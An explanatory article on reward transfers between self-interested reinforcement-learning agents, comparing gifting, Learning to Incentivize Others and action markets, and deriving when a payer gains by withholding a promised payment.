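# Broken payment promises between self-interested learning agents: causes, unstable training and remedies

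## Background: why learning agents pay each other to cooperate

An incentive payment between learning agents is a transfer of reward from one program, the payer, to another, the recipient, to change what the recipient learns to do. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, which studies several learning programs in a shared environment, use such payments to get agents with separate goals to cooperate. However, once the recipient has learned to cooperate, the payer can often take the benefit and withhold the payment. The agents may then stop cooperating.

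Online advertising shows why someone would build agents that pay each other. Advertisers already use automated agents to bid for them, and these agents may take part in thousands or even millions of auctions an hour. In *Games with Payments between Learning Agents*, Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024) ask when a self-interested advertiser would let its agent pay rival agents with the advertiser's own money, rather than a platform's or regulator's. Cooperation here means only that the agents in the game do better together. It may leave people outside the game worse off, and a seller would see cooperation between bidders as collusion.

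### Learning by reward, among other learners

A reinforcement-learning agent improves by trial and error. At each step it observes its situation, picks an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and training consists of adjusting the network's internal numbers, its parameters. One run from a starting position to an end, such as a single game, is an episode. The agent's return is the sum of its rewards from some point on, with later rewards counting for less:

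G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses γ = 0.99 for its agents, so a reward of 1 that arrives a hundred steps from now adds about 0.37 to the return. At γ = 0.9, it adds almost nothing. We can also read γ as the probability that the game continues after each step. This reading is more useful for promises, because a payer with no future dealings has little to lose by breaking a promise.

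Policy-gradient methods turn returns into behaviour in a fairly direct way. The agent plays an episode and then moves its parameters θ a small step:

θ ← θ + β Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) Gₜ

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gave to action aₜ in situation sₜ, Gₜ is the return from that step onward, and β sets the size of the update. The gradient ∇ log π is the direction in which to change the parameters to make the chosen action more probable. The return scales this change and determines its sign. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that a positive return makes the agent's course of action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Averaged over many episodes, the update depends on how an action compares with the alternatives, so an agent whose every option loses reward still moves towards the one that loses least.

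Several agents can each run this procedure separately, on their own observations and rewards. Researchers call them independent learners. Each agent treats the others as part of its environment, which keeps changing as they learn. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with two agents. When agent A updates its policy, agent B's best response changes, so B's best action in the same observed state varies over time. This is usually called the moving target problem. An agent that makes incentive payments uses this effect deliberately. It changes the rewards from which the recipient learns, and so changes the behaviour that the recipient's updates favour.

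### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Payments are of interest mainly in social dilemmas, situations in which each agent does better by not cooperating, yet all do worse if nobody cooperates. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Yang and colleagues and Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Get It in Writing*, use the same rewards for it. The first number in each cell goes to the agent choosing the row:

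| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

The four payoffs are conventionally written R = −1 for mutual cooperation, T = 0 for the temptation to defect on a cooperator, S = −3 for the "sucker" who cooperates alone, and P = −2 for mutual defection. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) lists the inequalities that make such a table a dilemma. Mutual cooperation must be better for an agent than mutual defection (R > P) and better than cooperating alone (R > S). The pair must also earn more in total when both cooperate than when one exploits the other (2R > T + S). Finally, agents must have a motive to defect, either greed (T > R) or fear of being the sucker (P > S). Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) point out in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* that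 the Prisoner's Dilemma has both motives.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, such that no agent can gain by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. Mutual defection is the only one here. Defecting earns 0 instead of −1 against a cooperator and −2 instead of −3 against a defector. Since it earns exactly 1 more in either case, any agent that cooperates even some of the time would gain by stopping. At the equilibrium each agent gets −2, although each would get −1 if both cooperated.

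Learning agents reach the same outcome by small steps. Suppose an agent's policy is a single number, its probability of cooperating. Yang and colleagues calculate that, in this game, raising that probability changes the agent's expected reward per round at a rate of −1, again whatever the other agent does, so every exact gradient update makes cooperation less likely. If the other agent pays p for each act of cooperation and nothing for defection, the rate becomes p − 1, so with a payment above 1 the updates make cooperation more likely.

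Suppose agent A pays agent B 1.5 for cooperating. B now does better to cooperate, but A still does better to defect because nobody is paying it to cooperate. A ends with 0 − 1.5 = −1.5, and B with −3 + 1.5 = −1.5. Both get more than the −2 they would get from mutual defection, so a purely selfish A would want to make the payment. Kolumbus and colleagues open with an example of a one-sided payment like this. The pair could still do better, since their total is −3 and mutual cooperation would give a total of −2. If each pays the other 1.5 for cooperating, both cooperate, the payments cancel, and each gets −1.

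A payoff table with one simultaneous choice can't represent a broken promise, though, because a promise is made first and broken later. Dilemmas that unfold over many steps are called sequential social dilemmas. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) defines them as games in which the policies that are best for each agent individually give everyone a lower return than a cooperative set of policies would, and in which a single defector could exploit the cooperation. A common example is Cleanup, a small grid world where apples grow only if somebody cleans a nearby river. Agents earn reward for eating apples but not for cleaning, so selfish agents wait by the apple patch for someone else to clean.

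### The Escape Room

The two-player Escape Room of Yang and colleagues is the simplest game that shows the whole payment problem. One agent can earn a reward of 10 by leaving through a door, but the door opens only if the other agent pulls a lever, which carries a penalty of 1. Walking to a closed door carries the same penalty. If nobody gets out, the episode ends after five steps.

An agent that looks only to its own reward will not pull the lever, since the other agent collects the 10. It will not walk to the door either unless it has reason to think that the other will pull. So both stay where they are and earn nothing. Now let the agent at the door pay 2 to the agent at the lever:

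| Outcome | Agent at the lever (recipient) | Agent at the door (payer) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lever pulled, no payment | −1 | 10 | 9 |
| Lever pulled, payment of 2 | 1 | 8 | 9 |

The payment creates no new reward, and the total is 9 with or without it. It gives the agent that pulls the lever enough of the gain to make pulling it worthwhile. Any payment above 1 and below 10, not just 2, leaves both agents better off than staying put. Yang and colleagues tried payments of 2, 1.5 and 1.1 when they gave ordinary policy-gradient agents an extra action for sending reward.

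The Escape Room is harsher than the Prisoner's Dilemma in one respect. Two cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma both gain even without a payment, whereas the agent at the lever in the Escape Room loses reward and gets nothing back unless the other agent pays it. If both agents can play either part, they could take turns over many episodes and average 4.5 each. But Yang and colleagues also describe an asymmetric version with fixed parts, in which the lever agent can never earn a positive reward from the game itself, so its only reason to cooperate is the payment.

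The second row of the table is the worrying one. Yang and colleagues let the paying agent see what the other has chosen before it acts. With the lever down and the door open, the payer can leave with 8 if it pays or 10 if it withholds. Withholding means not making a promised payment after the recipient has done its part.

A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of policies that forms a Nash equilibrium from every state the game could reach, not only from the starting state. This excludes agreements that look sound at the start but fail later. Christoffersen and colleagues use this concept to rule out empty threats. In Cleanup, for instance, an agent might refuse to clean under any contract (an agreed rule stating which transfers of reward follow which states or actions), and so discourage the others from proposing one, even though it would rather clean once a good contract was in force. That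 refusal can be part of a Nash equilibrium but not of a subgame-perfect one. The concept also rules out empty promises. If the Escape Room is played once and nothing compels the payer, no subgame-perfect equilibrium contains the payment of 2, because once the door is open the payer prefers to keep it.

### Spoken and unspoken promises

In most payment schemes the agents exchange no messages, so a promised reward is whatever the record of past payments has trained the recipient to act on. Payments reach the recipient as reward, and its learning updates make the paid action more probable. After enough episodes, the recipient takes that action at the start of an episode, before any payment has arrived. Its "expectation" of being paid need be nothing more than a policy shaped by past payments.

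This expectation persists after the payer stops paying, so the recipient keeps pulling the lever until enough unpaid episodes have weakened the habit. The learning lag is the number of updates or episodes a recipient needs to change its behaviour after payments change. It also matters when payments begin. Yang and colleagues observe that standard reinforcement learning maximises the return within one episode, whereas a payment changes the recipient's behaviour only after many updates, generally spread over several episodes. A payer that treats paying as just another action therefore bears the cost immediately and may see no benefit. The same lag keeps a short-sighted payer from seeing the damage done by stopping. Yang and colleagues' own method, Learning to Incentivize Others, has the payer take the recipient's next update into account.

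In other schemes, agents make explicit offers. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025) studies games in which each player can submit a side-payment contract before play. One of its everyday examples is governments subsidising firms for cutting greenhouse-gas emissions. In the scheme of Christoffersen and colleagues, one agent proposes a contract and any other agent can veto it. An explicit offer lets a recipient respond to a payment it has never received, provided it understands the offer. An agent trained from scratch can do so only after offers have come to predict reward.

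Outsiders can also detect a broken promise more easily when the offer was explicit, because they can compare the amount offered with the amount paid. For an unspoken promise, they have only the record of past payments, and a drop could be either withholding or normal fluctuation in the behavior of a payer that is still learning.

### Binding and self-enforcing arrangements

Neither kind of promise comes with a guarantee, and researchers use "enforced", their word for a guarantee, in two senses. Christoffersen and colleagues call a contract enforced when the environment itself applies the transfer. The agents' rewards change automatically, and "there is no concept of 'breaking' a contract". Leibo and colleagues list "norm enforcement" beside reciprocity among the ways of stabilising cooperation, and there the pressure comes from how the players treat one another.

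An arrangement is binding if an enforcer carries it out whether or not the parties still want it, so no party can withhold payment. The enforcer may be the environment, a program or a third party. An arrangement is self-enforcing if it has no enforcer and each party keeps it because keeping it is worth more than breaking it. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes examples of both. Its contracts impose payments on players who have agreed to them. Its repeated games have no enforcer, but a player who defects may meet the same partner again, and the partner remembers. Its reputation systems rely on similar pressure from new partners, who can look up the player's past.

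Under the contracts of Christoffersen and colleagues, payments are binding, but an agent that has accepted a contract can still take any action. The contract changes only the reward for that action.

Some models guarantee payment without mentioning an enforcer. In the model of Kolumbus and colleagues, each user chooses a payment rule at the outset and keeps it fixed long enough for the agents' learning to settle. This is a sensible way to isolate the incentive to offer payments, but because users cannot withhold payment, the model does not show whether they would want to change the rule once the other side had adapted. A payment is binding in a model if the payer cannot change it after the recipient has acted, whether or not the paper calls it "enforced".

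If the payer can change the payment, a builder needs to know why the payer would withhold it, how withholding it affects both agents' training, and what would prevent it.

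## Choosing a payment scheme: who pays, when, and who can stop

Payment schemes have very different rules on whether and how a payer can withhold a payment, even though researchers describe many of them in nearly the same words, as agents rewarding one another. Five questions reveal the differences that matter for broken promises.

1. Does the payment come out of the payer's own reward? If it does, it is a paid incentive, and the payer saves something by withholding. If the environment creates the reward, it is an unpaid incentive. The payer then saves nothing by withholding, but it also has little reason to keep payments small.
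2. Does the payment come before or after the recipient's action? A recipient that gets its reward first can keep it and do nothing. A recipient that acts first bears the opposite risk.
3. Does the payment depend on the action? The recipient's updates move towards cooperation only if cooperating brings more reward than not cooperating. A payment that arrives either way leaves that comparison unchanged.
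4. Does the payer make an explicit offer, and does the recipient see it before acting? If only the environment sees the offer, the recipient still has to learn from past payments what to expect.
5. Can the payer stop at will, and how soon? Some payers can stop at any step, some only when training changes their parameters, and some not at all once the recipient has acted.

The payer can be an outsider instead of one of the players. In *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018) studied an outside agent that watches the players and rewards or punishes them to make them cooperate. They then switched this agent off after a set number of episodes. In some games the players kept cooperating. Other games needed continued intervention, although the amounts needed fell over time. So a payer's freedom to stop does more harm in some games than in others.

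### Gifting: paying as one more action

In gifting, an agent pays by choosing a "give reward" action, just as it might choose to move left. Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the idea and tried it in Harvest, a grid world where ten agents collect apples worth 1 each. Apples regrow at a rate that depends on how many are left nearby, and a patch that the agents strip bare stays bare until the episode ends. An agent that gives fires a beam, and all the other agents in range share a gift worth 1 equally. Lupu and Precup compared three rules for who bears the cost:

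| Rule | Cost to the giver | Limit on giving | Reward added to the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum | 1 per gift | None | None |
| Fixed budget | None | 40 per episode | Up to 40 per giver |
| Replenishable budget | None | 1 for every 2 apples the giver has collected | Up to half the value of the apples |

A gift comes out of the giver's own reward only under the zero-sum rule. Under either budget rule, an agent cannot turn unspent budget into reward for itself, so it saves nothing by withholding gifts. But it doesn't gain directly by giving either, and giving uses up a step in which it could have gone after an apple. A recipient under a budget rule may therefore lose its payments simply because the giver neglects to make them.

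The added reward also makes results harder to interpret. Lupu and Precup report an average return that includes gifts received as well as apples eaten. With a fixed budget of 40 each, gifts alone could raise the average agent's return by as much as 40 without a single extra apple being eaten. Lupu and Precup also warn that a large budget could draw the agents away from the task. Anyone who builds such a scheme should record the reward from the environment separately.

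These rules don't tie a gift to what the recipient has done, so *On Learning Stable Cooperation in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with Paid Incentives* (Sun, Pieroth and colleagues, 2022) describes gifting as unconditional. A giver could learn to give only after it sees good behaviour, but the Harvest set-up makes this difficult. Lupu and Precup kept actions private and made the agents indistinguishable, because learning a separate gifting policy for every other agent would not scale. The beam also pays everyone in range, so an agent that has left the last apple on a patch gets the same share as one that has just eaten it.

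The recipient has the same difficulty in reverse, since it can't tell which agent has stopped giving. Lupu and Precup take two conditions for reciprocal altruism from biology. The parties must have many opportunities to help one another, and they must be able to identify cheaters. Harvest easily meets the first condition but not the second. The giver can stop at any step, and in training the agents almost stopped giving under all three rules.

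Random exploration can also produce payments that look like a commitment. Lupu and Precup's agents begin training by acting entirely at random, and the share of random actions then falls steadily, so many early gifts are accidental. If the recipient's policy adapts to them, it comes to depend on payments that no agent had any reason to promise and that will shrink as exploration does.

Later papers use the word "gifting" more loosely. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) describes it as one agent deliberately giving part of its payoff to another, which fits the zero-sum rule but not the budgets. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) uses it during training to steer self-interested agents towards the better equilibrium. If that outcome is an equilibrium even without gifts, the agents can safely stop paying once they reach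 it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of the original game, so the agents still need the payments.

### Why a "give reward" action is hard to learn

Yang and colleagues expected ordinary reinforcement learning to make poor use of an action like this, because its benefit comes only after a learning lag. A gift lowers the payer's return for the current episode, and any gain comes in later episodes, so the update makes giving less likely. A discount factor closer to 1 doesn't help, because the return contains no rewards from later episodes. When a later episode goes well, the payer's update credits the actions it took in that episode, which may not include a gift.

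In Yang and colleagues' experiments, agents with a give-reward action sometimes solved the symmetric Escape Room, but success varied widely between seeds. One remedy is to make the payer learn more slowly than the recipient. Yang and colleagues tried a payer that keeps its policy fixed while the recipient trains for many episodes, and then learns from its own average reward in test episodes at the end. This way, the payer's learning period includes the effect of its payments. However, they could apply this only to the version of the game with fixed payer and recipient roles, and the recipient had to learn quickly or each of the payer's learning periods would have been impractically long.

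### Learning to Incentivize Others

Yang and colleagues' main remedy, Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), gives each agent an ordinary policy, which chooses its moves, and a second neural network, the incentive function, which sets its payments. The incentive function takes the agent's own observation and the actions the other agents have just chosen, and outputs a payment to each of them between zero and a cap. Yang and colleagues set the cap at 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and at 2 in the Escape Room and Cleanup, high enough to outweigh what an agent loses by cooperating.

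In each step of the Escape Room, all agents first commit to their actions and disclose them. The incentive functions then compute the payments, and each agent receives its reward from the game together with whatever the others pay it. The payment therefore follows the action and can depend on it, but the payer makes no offer beforehand. Agent j's total reward in a step is

rⱼ = eⱼ + Σᵢ pᵢⱼ(oᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

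where eⱼ is its reward from the environment and the sum runs over all the other agents i. The payment pᵢⱼ from agent i to agent j depends on i's observation oᵢ and on the actions a₋ᵢ of everyone except i. The equation has no term for the payments that j itself makes.

Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents play an episode with their current policies and incentive functions.
2. Each agent updates its policy from that episode, using the total reward above. Its parameters θⱼ become θ′ⱼ.
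3. The agents play a second episode with the updated policies.
4. Each payer adjusts the parameters ηᵢ of its incentive function, according to how well it did in the second episode and how much it paid in the first.

The second episode is the important addition. A payment made in the first episode can affect it only by changing what the recipient has learned, so it gives the payer a measure of exactly the effect that an ordinary give-reward action misses. In the fourth step the payer tries to maximise

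Jᵢ − αLᵢ

where Jᵢ is its expected return from the environment in the second episode, Lᵢ is the discounted total of the payments it made in the first, and α sets how much those payments count. Jᵢ leaves out payments that agent i receives from others, since its policy already learns from them.

To find out how a change in its incentive function would alter Jᵢ, the payer uses the chain rule:

dJᵢ/dηᵢ = Σⱼ (dθ′ⱼ/dηᵢ) · (dJᵢ/dθ′ⱼ)

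The first factor measures how the payment rule changes what recipient j learns. It comes from differentiating j's own policy-gradient update:

dθ′ⱼ/dηᵢ = β Σₜ ∇ log πⱼ(aₜ | oₜ) · (dGⱼ,ₜ/dηᵢ)

Payments are part of the recipient's return Gⱼ,ₜ, and the return scales the update, so a larger payment for an action reinforces that action more strongly. The second factor measures how the recipient's new behaviour affects the payer. It has the form of an ordinary policy gradient, except that it uses the recipient's policy and the payer's return.

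In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both factors are simple numbers. Suppose the recipient cooperates with probability θ and receives p whenever it does. One exact update gives θ′ = θ + β(p − 1), so raising p by 1 raises θ′ by β. The payer gets 2 more when the recipient cooperates, whether the payer itself cooperates (−1 instead of −3) or defects (0 instead of −2). The product of the two factors, 2β, is positive at every value of p, so if payments cost nothing, each of the payer's updates raises the payment for cooperation. Yang and colleagues use the same calculation to prove that two LIO agents reach mutual cooperation in this game.

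LIO accounts for only one of the recipient's updates at a time. It can capture how a payment will make the recipient more cooperative in the next episode, but not how repeatedly skipping payments will gradually end that cooperation over twenty episodes. Yang and colleagues suggest differentiating through a longer sequence of the recipient's updates, but leave this for future work.

In its basic form, LIO also requires the payer to have access to the recipients' parameters and gradients. *D3C* (2020), which compares LIO with a rival method, argues that this makes LIO hard to scale and decentralise. Yang and colleagues built a decentralised version, in which the payer estimates the recipient's policy from its observed actions and differentiates through a simulated update to that estimate. But the payer still has to know or estimate the recipient's observations and rewards, which separate companies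 deploying competing agents would not normally share.

### What LIO charges the payer

The cost term αLᵢ affects only the incentive function. The payer's policy learns from rewards with no payments deducted, and Yang and colleagues justify this by arguing that the policy doesn't decide the payments. They agree that if an agent pays through a give-reward action, its policy should bear the cost, because the policy selected that action.

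Suppose that, in Cleanup, training charged a harvester's policy whenever the harvester's incentive function paid the cleaner. The policy cannot change the payment rule, but it controls where the harvester walks and therefore what it observes. It might learn to avoid places where the incentive function tends to pay. The harvester would then collect fewer apples, and the payment rule would be no better than before.

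The size of the charge is a delicate matter. The incentive function registers the cost of a payment immediately, whereas both agents need time to learn its effects. Yang and colleagues found that the cost term pushes payments towards zero as soon as training begins, and that if α is too large they stay there. With α at zero, the payer may hand out rewards that serve no purpose. They ended up with different arrangements for each game:

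- In the Prisoner's Dilemma they set α to 0, so payments carried no cost at all.
- In Cleanup they set it to 0.0001. A payment of 2 then counts as a loss of 0.0002, while an apple is worth 1.
- In the Escape Room they set it to 1, but trained the cost part separately, with a learning rate a tenth of that for the rest of the objective.

LIO's payments are therefore unpaid incentives. The cost term discourages waste during training, but it doesn't take the recipient's gain from anyone. *D3C* describes the term as a penalty meant to keep the budget approximately balanced, and with these settings the approximation is loose. Sun and colleagues object more strongly that LIO agents can create new value by paying, so the payments may exceed the benefit they bring. Yang and colleagues don't count payments the same way throughout their results. For some Escape Room runs, they plot total reward minus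 the payments given, although the policies did not learn from that quantity.

In Sun and colleagues' paid version for the Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent's reward is its payoff from the game, plus what it receives, minus what it gives. An agent that defects on a cooperator while paying it 1.5 therefore gets −1.5, whereas LIO's policy would learn from a reward of 0. Every update to the payment for cooperation also includes a negative term whose size equals the recipient's probability of cooperating, so the downward pressure on the payment grows as the recipient becomes more dependable. Whether this pressure is strong enough to undo the cooperation depends on the payoffs and the learning rates.

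An LIO agent's incentive function is separate from its policy, so only the incentive function can withhold a payment. Any update may lower the amount it gives for the same action. In the Escape Room, agents also observe the total they have already given in the current episode, so an incentive function could learn to pay once and then stop. Yang and colleagues note that the payer in one run did not always pay, and they suggest that payments may become unnecessary under LIO once the recipient already leans towards cooperating. They present this as a saving, but it withholds payment from a recipient that has learned to expect it.

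### Action markets

In an action market, the payer offers a price for a particular action, and the environment transfers the price if the other agent performs it. Schmid, Belzner and colleagues (2018), in *Action Markets in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extend each agent's choice at every step to include an offer alongside its own move. With two agents, agent 1's reward is

r₁ = R₁ + p₂δ₂₁ − p₁δ₁₂

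where R₁ is its reward from the game and p₁ is the price it offers. The switch δ₁₂ equals 1 if agent 2 performs the action that agent 1 offered to pay for, and 0 otherwise. The switch δ₂₁ does the same for agent 2's offer. The payment is paid, conditional on the action, and comes after it.

Schmid and colleagues tested the market in the Coin Game, a grid world where two agents collect coins of two colours. An agent gets 1 for any coin, but if it takes a coin of the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. A coin's owner would therefore pay up to 3 to get it instead of losing it. To keep the choice manageable, Schmid and colleagues allowed offers only for a step that takes the other agent further from the coin, at a fixed price of 1.25. This is more than the other agent would get from the coin and less than the owner would lose. The owner can spend at most 2.5 on each coin, which is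 enough for two trades and still below the 3 at stake. After two trades, it has nothing left to offer, and the other agent can turn back towards the coin.

In an action market, both agents choose at the same time, so the recipient doesn't see the current offer before it acts. The environment receives the explicit offer and uses it to settle the trade, but the recipient can only judge from experience whether stepping back is likely to earn a payment. In this respect, an action market is more like gifting than the terms "buying" and "selling" suggest.

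Schmid and colleagues state that they assume agents cannot make offers and then fail to honour them. The environment acts as a neutral auctioneer that matches offers with actions and adjusts the rewards. Once an offer and an action match, the payment is binding, but the payer does not have to make the same offer at the next step. If it has paid the recipient to step back ten times in a row and makes no offer the eleventh time, the recipient steps back unpaid and the payer has broken no market rule.

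The payer has a motive to withhold offers, because the market pays for every matching action, including steps back that the other agent would have taken anyway. The number of trades in the Coin Game rose early in training and then slowly declined. Schmid and colleagues suspect that payers were holding back offers in the hope of getting the action free, and add that this could cause distrust and threaten future trades. An enforcer that guarantees each trade therefore doesn't guarantee that the payer will keep offering the trades the recipient has come to rely on.

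### Shares, debts and solvency

*Stochastic Market Games* (Schmid, Belzner and colleagues, 2021) generalizes the action market. After every step, a market function computes new rewards from the state, the agents' offers and their original rewards. The framework also includes a shareholder market, in which agents trade stakes in one another's success. If one agent offers to sell a share and another asks to buy, the buyer receives a fixed dividend out of the seller's return from then on. An agent can charge for a share or give it away to bring the other agent's interests closer to its own.

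The shareholder market puts no condition on the buyer's actions, but it can still encourage cooperation because the buyer gains when the seller does. Suppose the agent at the lever in the Escape Room holds a share entitling it to a fifth of the other agent's reward of 10. It loses 1 by pulling the lever and receives a dividend of 2. Any share above a tenth would make pulling worthwhile. The seller can decline to sell, but once it has sold, the environment pays the dividend, so the seller cannot wait until the lever is pulled and then keep the whole 10.

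Both markets need a rule for payers that can't pay. *Stochastic Market Games* keeps a balance sheet of what each agent owes every other agent and treats an agent as solvent when it has earned a positive reward. An insolvent agent doesn't pay until it becomes solvent, and some debts are still unpaid when the episode ends. The designer can instead let agents pay when their reward is zero or negative, which lowers their reward further.

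The solvency rule can decide whether a payment scheme works at all. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with rewards of 0, −1, −2 and −3, no agent ever earns a positive reward, so under this rule no agent could ever make a payment without the option to go into debt. Adding 4 to every reward would make every agent solvent without changing the dilemma.

An otherwise binding arrangement can also fail when the payer is insolvent. The recipient has done the work and the environment has recorded the debt, but the reward that should reinforce the recipient's action comes late or never. A payer might learn to make offers when it expects to earn nothing before the episode ends. The balance sheet is part of the game's state, so a recipient that observes it could in principle learn to avoid working for heavily indebted agents. A designer can avoid the problem by making the payer set aside the payment when it makes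 the offer.

The Prisoner's Dilemma results in *Stochastic Market Games* are evidence for fines rather than for incentive payments, because only a negative price increased cooperation in that game. Schmid and colleagues set the price at −1.9. When the price is negative, an agent that performs the action named in an offer pays the agent that named it, so the "offer" is really a fine. *Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents*, by Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien, uses the same matching rule explicitly as a punishment, and the fine goes to the punisher to make up for what it loses by punishing.

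### Where the designs stand now

Researchers now treat gifting, LIO and action markets mainly as predecessors and points of comparison. In *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Phan, Sommer and colleagues (2024) criticise gifting and LIO as one-way, because a recipient can neither reply to a payment nor penalise the payer. A recipient that stops getting paid can therefore respond only by slowly unlearning its cooperation. Phan and colleagues' method lets the recipient reply by accepting or rejecting a token of acknowledgment.

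Phan and colleagues also object that markets depend on a central function and that the number of choices grows exponentially with the number of agents. *Stochastic Market Games* limits this growth by letting each agent make an offer to only one other agent at a time. With 16 agents, each agent in the action market still has 244 choices at every step, compared with four in the original game. Phan and colleagues add that markets give agents no way to penalise one another, but this overlooks the negative prices.

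The most recent criticism concerns the size of the payments. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) reports that LIO produced a high level of cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with its original rewards, but did worse when all the rewards were rescaled, which left the dilemma itself unchanged. The paper attributes this to learned payments that are tied to the absolute scale of reward. LIO's hand-set cap creates a similar risk. If a designer tripled every reward in the Escape Room and left the cap at 2, the largest possible payment would not cover the penalty of 3 for pulling the lever. In the paper's replacement scheme, agents exchange the differences between their rewards, so the transfers scale with the game's rewards.

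Work on language-model agents has moved towards agreements that the parties accept in advance. Tewolde and colleagues, for example, have agents propose contracts in their tests. They also cite the economists Jackson and Wilkie, who showed that side payments do not bring about cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma when each player commits to them on its own. Making a one-sided promise binding is therefore not always enough to secure cooperation.

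### Who can stop paying, and when

The three original designs leave the payer different opportunities to withhold:

| Design | Does the payer bear the cost? | Who can stop paying | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gifting | Yes under the zero-sum rule, no under the budget rules | The payer's policy, by not choosing the gift action | At any step, including just after the recipient has cooperated |
| LIO | Only through a penalty in the incentive function's training | The payer's incentive function; the policy has no say | After any training update, or within an episode if the function has learned to pay less in some situations |
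| Action market | Yes | The payer's policy, by making no further offers | Before any new trade, but not once an offer and an action have matched; under the solvency rule, a payer without income pays late or never |

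## Checking whether the payer gains by withholding the payment

A payer that is free to stop paying may still do better by continuing. To check, a builder needs to know what the payer saves by withholding, what it loses once the recipient stops cooperating, and how long the recipient takes to stop. The builder also needs to know whether the payer's training takes the later loss into account, because in many systems it doesn't.

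### A single encounter

In a single game of the Escape Room, a payer that has promised 2 gets 10 by withholding the payment and 8 by making it. A recipient that foresees this doesn't pull the lever, so both agents end with nothing, even though the payer would have been better off giving 2 to get 10. A larger offer strengthens the incentive to withhold, because the payer would save more by breaking its promise.

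If the payer gains by withholding the payment, a far-sighted recipient will expect that and won't cooperate at all. Learning agents usually lack this foresight. An agent that has trained with a reliable payer pulls the lever because pulling has brought reward, so the payer can take advantage of it by withholding the payment.

### Why voluntary gifts leave the equilibria unchanged

*Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* proves a general result for games in which all agents choose once, at the same time. Each agent i picks an action and also a gift gᵢ of zero or more, which the other N − 1 agents share equally. Its payoff is then

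μᵢ(s) − gᵢ + (1/(N − 1)) Σⱼ gⱼ

where μᵢ(s) is its payoff in the original game when the agents play the actions s, and the sum runs over the gifts of all the other agents. Agent i's own gift appears only with a minus sign. Whatever the others do, it would get exactly gᵢ more by choosing the same action and giving nothing, so no Nash equilibrium contains a positive gift.

The game with gifts therefore has the same pure equilibria (those in which no agent randomises) as the game without them. If we add a gift of zero for every agent to an equilibrium of the original game, no agent can gain by changing its action, because the actions were already in equilibrium, and giving something would only reduce its payoff. Conversely, every gift in an equilibrium of the game with gifts is zero, so the payoffs are those of the original game and the actions must be in equilibrium there too.

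Christoffersen and colleagues cite this result to argue that gifting cannot change a game's underlying incentives. The contracts they propose can change these incentives because an agent that has signed one cannot refuse to pay.

The proof assumes that agents choose gifts and actions together, but the payer in the Escape Room can wait to see whether the recipient pulls the lever. Even with this option, if the recipient pulls the lever and the payer pays, the payer gains 2 by switching to a policy that never pays. The recipient then gains 1 by staying where it is instead of pulling the lever.

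The result also suggests a quick first test, which is whether each agent would still cooperate without payments if the others did. In the Stag Hunt, each agent would. Two agents get 2 each if they hunt together and 1 each if they forage, and an agent that hunts alone loses 6 in the medium-risk version. Hunting together is an equilibrium even without payments, but learners often miss it because the loss from hunting alone is so large. *Emergent Prosociality* trained pairs of agents on this game 1,024 times from random starting points. They ended up hunting together in 8.6% of runs without gifts and 21.4% with them. In one run that began with frequent gifts, the agents gradually stopped giving but kept hunting.

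Withholding does no harm in games that pass this test, so a builder has little to check in them. The Prisoner's Dilemma and the Escape Room fail it and need the rest of the analysis.

### Repeated encounters

Repetition can give the payer a reason to pay. *Emergent Prosociality* notes that repeated games may have new equilibria in which one agent's policy depends on receiving a gift. For example, the recipient might pull the lever only while the payer keeps paying.

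The two conditions derived next do not come from published work, but the reasoning is standard in the theory of repeated games. Let p be the payment and b the payer's benefit from the recipient's cooperation in each episode, compared with what the payer would get if cooperation had ended. Let d be the discount factor from one episode to the next, which is separate from the factor γ that discounts rewards within an episode. Suppose the recipient stops cooperating for good after one unpaid episode.

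- If the payer always pays, it gets b − p in every episode, worth (b − p)/(1 − d) in total.
- If it withholds now, it gets b once and nothing afterwards.

Paying is at least as good if (b − p)/(1 − d) ≥ b. Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives b − p ≥ b − db, which simplifies to

d ≥ p/b

In the Escape Room, p/b is 2/10, so d must be at least 0.2. If we read d as the probability of another episode, the payer should keep its promise even when it has only a one in five chance of meeting the recipient again. This assumes that the payer never knows which episode is the last and that the recipient reacts immediately.

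### How a learning lag changes the answer

A recipient with a learning lag of k episodes goes on cooperating for k unpaid episodes before it stops. The payer that withholds now gets b in each of those episodes, worth b(1 − dᵏ)/(1 − d) in total, and nothing afterwards. Paying is at least as good if

(b − p)/(1 − d) ≥ b(1 − dᵏ)/(1 − d)

which simplifies to

dᵏ ≥ p/b

When k = 1, this is the earlier condition. With d = 0.99 and p/b = 0.2, it holds up to k = 160. If the lag is any longer, the payer gains by withholding, even though it values the next episode at 99% of the present one. A lag that long is quite possible. In their two-player Escape Room runs, Yang and colleagues took 1,000 episodes just to reduce the agents' random exploration to its final level.

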